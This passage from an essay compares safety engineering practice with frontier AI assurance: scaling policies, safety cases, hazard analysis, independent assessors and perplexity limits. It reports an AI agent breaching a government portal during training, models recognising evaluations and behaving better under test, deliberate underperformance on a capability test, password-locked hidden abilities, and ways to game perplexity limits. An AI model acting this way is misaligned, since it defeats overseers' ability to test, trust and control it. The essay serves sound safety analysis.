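The danger was detectable, but OpenAI found the breach only in a later review of its records of billions of training and evaluation runs. Detection took up to 54 days, whereas a light curtain must respond within a fraction of a second. By then, stopping the agent could not have undone the breach. Even an immediate stop would have left the weakness in the portal for anyone else to find, and only Services Australia could repair it. Reaching a safe state therefore depended on telling the agency, which OpenAI emailed about four weeks after recording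 the breach internally.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said that the unauthorised access had happened during internal training and evaluation. Engineers test a light curtain with a rod in place of a hand, so a failed test injures nobody. But OpenAI's agent was connected to real websites, so a failure during development reached somebody else's equipment before there was a release to assess.

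A supervisor might have stopped the agent earlier. The agent's failed attempt to get unpublished data from the health institute was a warning sign, and a rule could have paused the run until a person had reviewed it. A list of permitted websites would have helped less, because the portal was public, the task gave the agent a reason to use it, and the attack went through the public interface. Running the agent on stored copies of websites would have kept it away from the real server, but the test would have been less realistic, since a stored copy cannot answer a query that nobody made when saving it.

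## What frontier model assurance borrows from safety engineering

Frontier model developers make most of their safety argument shortly before a release. No standard like IEC 61508 specifies how dependable a model must be, so each company has written its own rules for deciding this. Several ideas in these rules come from safety engineering.

### Thresholds, evaluations and safeguards

Anthropic published the first such rules, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, which became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

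The frameworks work in roughly the same way. A company names a few dangerous abilities in advance and describes the capability threshold at which each would require stronger protection. Before releasing a model, it runs evaluations to check whether the model has reached any of these thresholds. If it has, or if the company can't rule that out, the company adds safeguards, such as better protection against theft of the weights and a second model that blocks dangerous answers. It then reports the results in a system card.

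Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. For each one it recommends an argument that any developer whose models reach the threshold should be able to make:

| What the models can do | What the developer should argue |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
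| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | The same is true of threat actors in general, including well-funded ones |
| Work with access to sensitive assets and some capacity for subterfuge | The models will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Neither states nor malicious insiders can misuse the models, and the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves |

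Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relied on AI Safety Levels, which were fixed packages of safeguards. Anthropic now recommends a "strong argument" instead, because it can't yet say in advance which evaluations and safeguards will be enough. This is a move from something like IEC 61508's tables of techniques towards a safety case. Anthropic points out that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

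Anthropic has also dropped its commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors do. The arguments in the table are now recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't unconditionally promise to follow alone. It reasons that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. Anthropic's reasoning may well be right about the total risk, but it is foreign to functional safety, where a press manufacturer can't justify a lower SIL by pointing out that other manufacturers sell presses without light curtains.

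The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives outsiders more to check. Its chapter on safety and security applies to models that pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A company that signs this chapter must assess the risks of mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. It must also define in advance how much risk it will accept, send the EU's AI Office a report when it puts the model on the market, and report serious incidents within fixed periods. But each company sets its own risk levels, so the AI Office can hold a company to its own commitments but has no common figure, like the failure rates in IEC 61508, to apply to all of them.

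### Safety cases for frontier models

The idea of writing safety cases for frontier models comes mainly from two 2024 papers. *Safety Cases*, by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, sorts the possible arguments into four kinds. An inability argument holds that a model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, just as a press too weak to bruise a finger needs no light curtain. A control argument relies on safeguards to keep a more capable model from causing one. A trustworthiness argument holds that the model will behave well even where nothing would stop it from doing harm. A deference argument relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned trust. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to depend on inability at first and on the other kinds as models became more capable.

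*Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Buhl, Sett and colleagues, says that a safety case should contain a scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and describes how companies and governments could use one. Both papers cite the record of safety cases in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The UK's AI Security Institute has since published sketches and templates for particular claims, such as that a model cannot help with serious cyberattacks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their frameworks.

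In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that this literature has taken the name from safety engineering but left out much of the method. They work at the University of York, which also produced AMLAS.

Part of their criticism concerns timing. In the older industries, engineers start a safety case when they start the design and update it until the product is scrapped. Clymer and colleagues write theirs for a "deployment window" and focus on the decision to deploy. According to Feakins and colleagues, this leads developers to argue that a model is safe because they tested it and found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and testing them by firing birds into them is only one step in the safety argument. For a frontier model, the equivalent decisions would include what to leave out of the training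 text and whether to adopt a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to follow.

The comparison with engines is fair about the timing, but it overstates how useful a model's development records are. An engineer can calculate roughly how large a bird a fan blade will withstand from the blade's shape and material, but nobody can calculate what a model will refuse to do from a list of its training texts. Tests therefore have to support more of the argument for a model than for an engine, however carefully the developer documents each decision.

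Feakins and colleagues also find the hazard analysis thin. Clymer and colleagues count an outcome as catastrophic if it causes billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A badly specified goal can do harm long before the damage reaches that scale, and Feakins and colleagues ask at what point it would count as a hazard. They want developers to keep a hazard log, which lists every hazard and the actions people must take to reduce the risk. They also criticise a template for a cyberattack case because it cites evidence directly for the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of attack, without explaining why the evidence supports that claim.

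Their sharpest point is that the good record of safety cases in other industries is no evidence of how well they will work for AI unless developers also adopt the methods that made them work. Developers adopted safety cases because of that record.

Supporters can reply that the technology is new and that they always intended the methods to develop. Buhl and colleagues wrote that it was still largely unclear what a safety case for a frontier model would look like, and researchers at the AI Security Institute have published a list of open problems. Feakins and colleagues accept that the field is new but argue that the lessons they draw from safety engineering still apply. This is clearly true of hazard logs, which require only a list and people to maintain it.

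It is less clear that developers can borrow safety engineering's answer to how much risk to accept. Feakins and colleagues recommend the British principle of reducing risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. They also observe that the severity of an existential catastrophe appears to be infinite. If so, multiplying that severity by any probability above zero gives an infinite risk. No safeguard could then cost too much, so a developer could not use the principle to decide when to stop reducing risk.

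Practice has also changed a little since the criticised papers appeared. Companies that sign the EU code promise lighter evaluations at set points during development as well as full ones before release. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all its critical development work and to search them for problems, including training data that conflict with its published constitution.

### A structured search for hazards

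Developers could adopt Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an established method that engineers use in aviation, railways and defence. With most older methods, engineers look for parts that may fail. But accidents also happen when every part works and the parts interact badly, as when a Cruise car pulled over with a woman beneath it. Engineers therefore use STPA to look for commands that may be wrong, whether they come from a person, a program or an AI agent.

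Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, tried the method on an AI company that uses an agent for its own research. The agent can read secret code, and nobody knows whether it can be trusted. In four stages, the analyst lists the losses the company wants to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, maps who or what gives orders to whom, asks how each order could be unsafe, and looks for the causes. Mylius listed six losses, including the theft of research, and took 18 hazards from an existing threat model.

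The third stage always uses the same four questions. Suppose the company's safety team can order the agent shut down. The team might fail to give the order during a leak, give it when nothing has leaked, give it too late, or keep the agent off for too long. People in a meeting would probably think of the first possibility and might well forget the last. The harm from an unnecessary shutdown is less obvious, but a team that has caused one may hesitate the next time.

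Frontier developers say they look for hazards through workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts. Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that such unstructured methods may miss. This is plausible, but we don't know what the companies' workshops did miss. Mylius also cites a pilot study at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in existing systems. Finding those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, though the judgement was made with hindsight.

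The demonstration covers only the period after deployment and assumes that other teams have already developed and tested the safeguards. It therefore has the same gap that Feakins and colleagues complain about, although engineers can start STPA as early as the first design. Mylius expects language models to take over part of the work, which would make it cheaper. But these models may miss the same hazards as the model under analysis, since language models tend to make the same errors.

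### Models that recognise tests

All testing under the base standards depends on the tested item behaving the same way during a test as it does in use. A light curtain does so because it cannot tell an inspector's rod from a finger. If an item behaves differently during a test, the test is worthless as evidence, yet no clause tells anyone to check for this. In the known exceptions in conventional engineering, people designed the item to behave differently. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and run cleanly only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

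The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 requires analysts to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions in the hazard analysis, but refers them to security standards for the details. Those standards deal with protecting the equipment from people who attack it.

Language models can often tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were tests. They scored each model by how often it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Both did better on transcripts of agents than on ordinary chats. The models tested date from early 2025, and today's probably do better.

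A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves, and OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found in 2025 that it sometimes does. They trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as breaking a rule and hiding it, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be under test. It acted covertly less often when the researchers made it more aware of this, and more often when they made it less aware. They could not rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement. Feakins and colleagues use the drop in covert actions as an example of risk reduction and suggest that a developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. If some of the improvement exists only in tests, the residual risk is higher than the tests show.

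In about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it might be in a test, according to Anthropic's 2025 system card. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

The effect on a test result is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a model does something dangerous in a share *p* of real tasks of some kind. It recognises a share *r* of the tests and always behaves well in those. The chance that *n* tests find nothing is then about

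e^(−(1 − *r*)*pn*)

The zero-failure rule requires *n* = 3/((1 − *r*)*p*) tests to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, where *r* is the fraction of tests the model recognises. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 tests if the model recognises none of them and 30,000 if it recognises nine out of ten. If it recognises all of them, no number is enough. The tester doesn't know *r* either, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The unrecognised tests may also miss the most dangerous situations, which are often the hardest to stage convincingly.

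An inability argument also treats a low score as proof that the model can't do something. In 2024, Apollo Research gave several models an arithmetic test, along with a document indicating that a score above 50% would lead the developers to remove their skill at arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet normally got 99% right, but it got 34% after reading the document. A low score can therefore mean either that a model lacks an ability or that it is deliberately underperforming, and a developer who makes an inability argument has to rule out the second explanation. The test doesn't show that any model has concealed a dangerous ability, since arithmetic is harmless and the hint was strong.

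A developer can check for a hidden ability by training the model on the task before testing it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models that concealed an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations of the task often fully restored the ability. This is the best available replacement for the assumption that testing shows what a component can do, although an ability might be harder to recover if a model came to hide it without researchers training it to.

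The frontier frameworks have mostly restated the assumption. Companies that sign the EU code promise to minimise the risk that a model deceives them during an evaluation. Anthropic says in its policy that models may get better at detecting and manipulating tests, which is one reason it does not guarantee that it will always be able to rule out sabotage. For models that can automate research, it wants analysts to consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

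*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed cases in which models reached beyond their test environments.

After the Volkswagen scandal, the EU began to require on-road emissions tests with portable equipment. The nearest equivalent is monitoring a model in real use. This reveals how the model behaves when nothing suggests it is being tested, but only after real users are exposed to the model.

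### The independent assessor

The base standards don't leave the judgement of safety to the people who built the system. For the design work, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 sets a minimum degree of independence for each level:

| Level | Who may assess the system |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | A person who did not work on it |
| SIL 2 | Such a person, or a separate department if the design is novel or complex |
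| SIL 3 | A separate department, or a separate organisation if the design is novel or complex |
| SIL 4 | A separate organisation |

A separate organisation has its own management and resources. The assessor must have access to everyone who worked on the system and to all relevant information and equipment. The assessor must then recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection.

Manufacturers usually choose and pay their own certifiers, which works tolerably because the certifier applies a published standard that the manufacturer didn't write. IEC 61508 can assume such a standard exists because it is one. An outside evaluator of a frontier model has no such standard. The developer decides which versions the evaluator may test and for how long, and has often written the thresholds too.

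The thresholds also leave much to judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automated research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Who makes an assessment matters more when it is subjective.

Developers have taken some steps towards independent review. Anthropic plans to have at least one disinterested outside expert review its reports on highly capable models. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, has been able to request a review, and the reviewers have needed its approval. The company's managers therefore no longer have the final say over who reviews the reports, which goes further than ordinary practice under IEC 61508. The EU code also asks for independent outside evaluators,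 but allows exceptions, for instance if a company has searched for a qualified one and found none.

On 29 September 2026, the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord. It describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is two pages long and creates no legal duties. Mascellino reports that President Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The auditor is supposed to assess whether the controls work, but this requires a standard for how well they have to work, and nobody has agreed on one yet.

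### The dismissals at OpenAI

Access to people, one part of independence, caused a dispute ten days later. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had both written about safety cases, and Mylius's analysis is based on a sketch by Korbak and colleagues.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further details. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident involving its agents. He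 said that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety before its near-term interests.

An outsider can't tell from these statements who is right. Both could be partly true, since a company can enforce a confidentiality rule in good faith and still make its staff afraid to talk to evaluators. The researchers said they feared that staff would become afraid to disagree openly about safety.

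Under IEC 61508, an engineer who answers an assessor's questions is doing what the standard requires. Manufacturers normally protect their own trade secrets with a confidentiality agreement that binds the assessor. By OpenAI's own account, its policies on sensitive information determined what the researchers were allowed to do, and the company judged whether they had complied. METR could be formally independent of OpenAI and still learn less if employees were unsure what they could safely tell it.

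So the frontier frameworks restate the need for an outside assessor but mostly keep the assumption that the assessor can see everything relevant. Anthropic raises another difficulty in its policy: AI systems may soon do much of the research behind a risk assessment. An evaluator with its own offices and funding is less independent than it seems if it uses the developer's model to read the transcripts.

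### Capability levels and integrity levels

Feakins and colleagues suggest that the capability levels in frontier frameworks could be analogous to safety integrity levels (SILs). A higher level on either scale calls for more protection, but a SIL grades the protection itself, whereas a capability threshold describes how much harm the model could do, which corresponds to the force of the die on the press.

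A framework could set how reliable a protection must be according to the severity of the hazard. It might require, for instance, that if a model can help a novice make a chemical weapon, its filters miss fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests for such help. Anthropic instead promises that its filters will be at least as robust as the first ones it used for this purpose, and recommends a strong case that users can't reliably get around them. This is a reasonable choice, because a miss rate would not stay constant. A relay wears out regardless of how much damage its failure would do, but people who want to get past a filter keep trying new wordings until one works. Still, the choice leaves the frameworks without a scale for protection to match the one they have for hazards.

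In late 2026 the two largest American developers discussed a simpler scale. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that companies use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

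exp( −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n* )

A model that gives each correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and one that gives each a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, so lower is better. The logarithm of perplexity is the "loss" that developers watch during pretraining, the first stage of training.

Pachocki published the figures for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI code that the company had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity itself fell by 2% a year before the change and by 14% a year after it.

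Pachocki suggested common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone. Such a limit has advantages over a list of dangerous abilities. Companies already measure perplexity, and it keeps changing after models reach the maximum score on other tests. It also probably avoids much of the problem of models recognising tests, because developers measure it before the later training that turns a text predictor into an agent.

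Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. But Kaplan pointed out that pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic is concerned that a limit on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Companies could also use the wait to find better ways to train.

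OpenAI's own models support Kaplan's point. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit based on perplexity alone would have treated those two models as nearly the same.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated the size of this gap from models with public weights. Among reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as the best scores did overall, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of the leading companies, two years under a fixed limit would produce roughly as much progress as one year without it. Ivanov doubts that the figure would transfer, especially if companies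 had no other way to improve their models.

Comparing companies is difficult too, because each splits text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models give a passage the same total probability, 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 50, the first has a perplexity of 2 and the second 4, although they predict the passage equally well. Dividing the log probability by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this part of the problem.

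Deliberate evasion is harder to prevent. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives any token containing a Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite. Auditors would notice that trick but would probably miss some subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal and consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case. Larsen also co-wrote the 2024 paper by Clymer and colleagues.

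Perplexity cannot serve as an integrity level because it doesn't measure how well any safeguard works. A perplexity limit is more like the force limit for robots that work beside people without a fence. These robots need no light curtain as long as the force of any contact with a person stays below the limit. Committees could set such limits because researchers had measured how much pressure people can bear on each part of the body. Nobody has measured the perplexity at which a model becomes dangerous, and that level may keep changing with enough reinforcement learning.

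The milestone in Pachocki's proposal is closer to an integrity level than the limit is, because it concerns how well developers can monitor their models. To serve as an integrity level, it would need a number, such as the share of dangerous actions a monitor may miss, and someone to check it. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki doesn't specify who would adjudicate.
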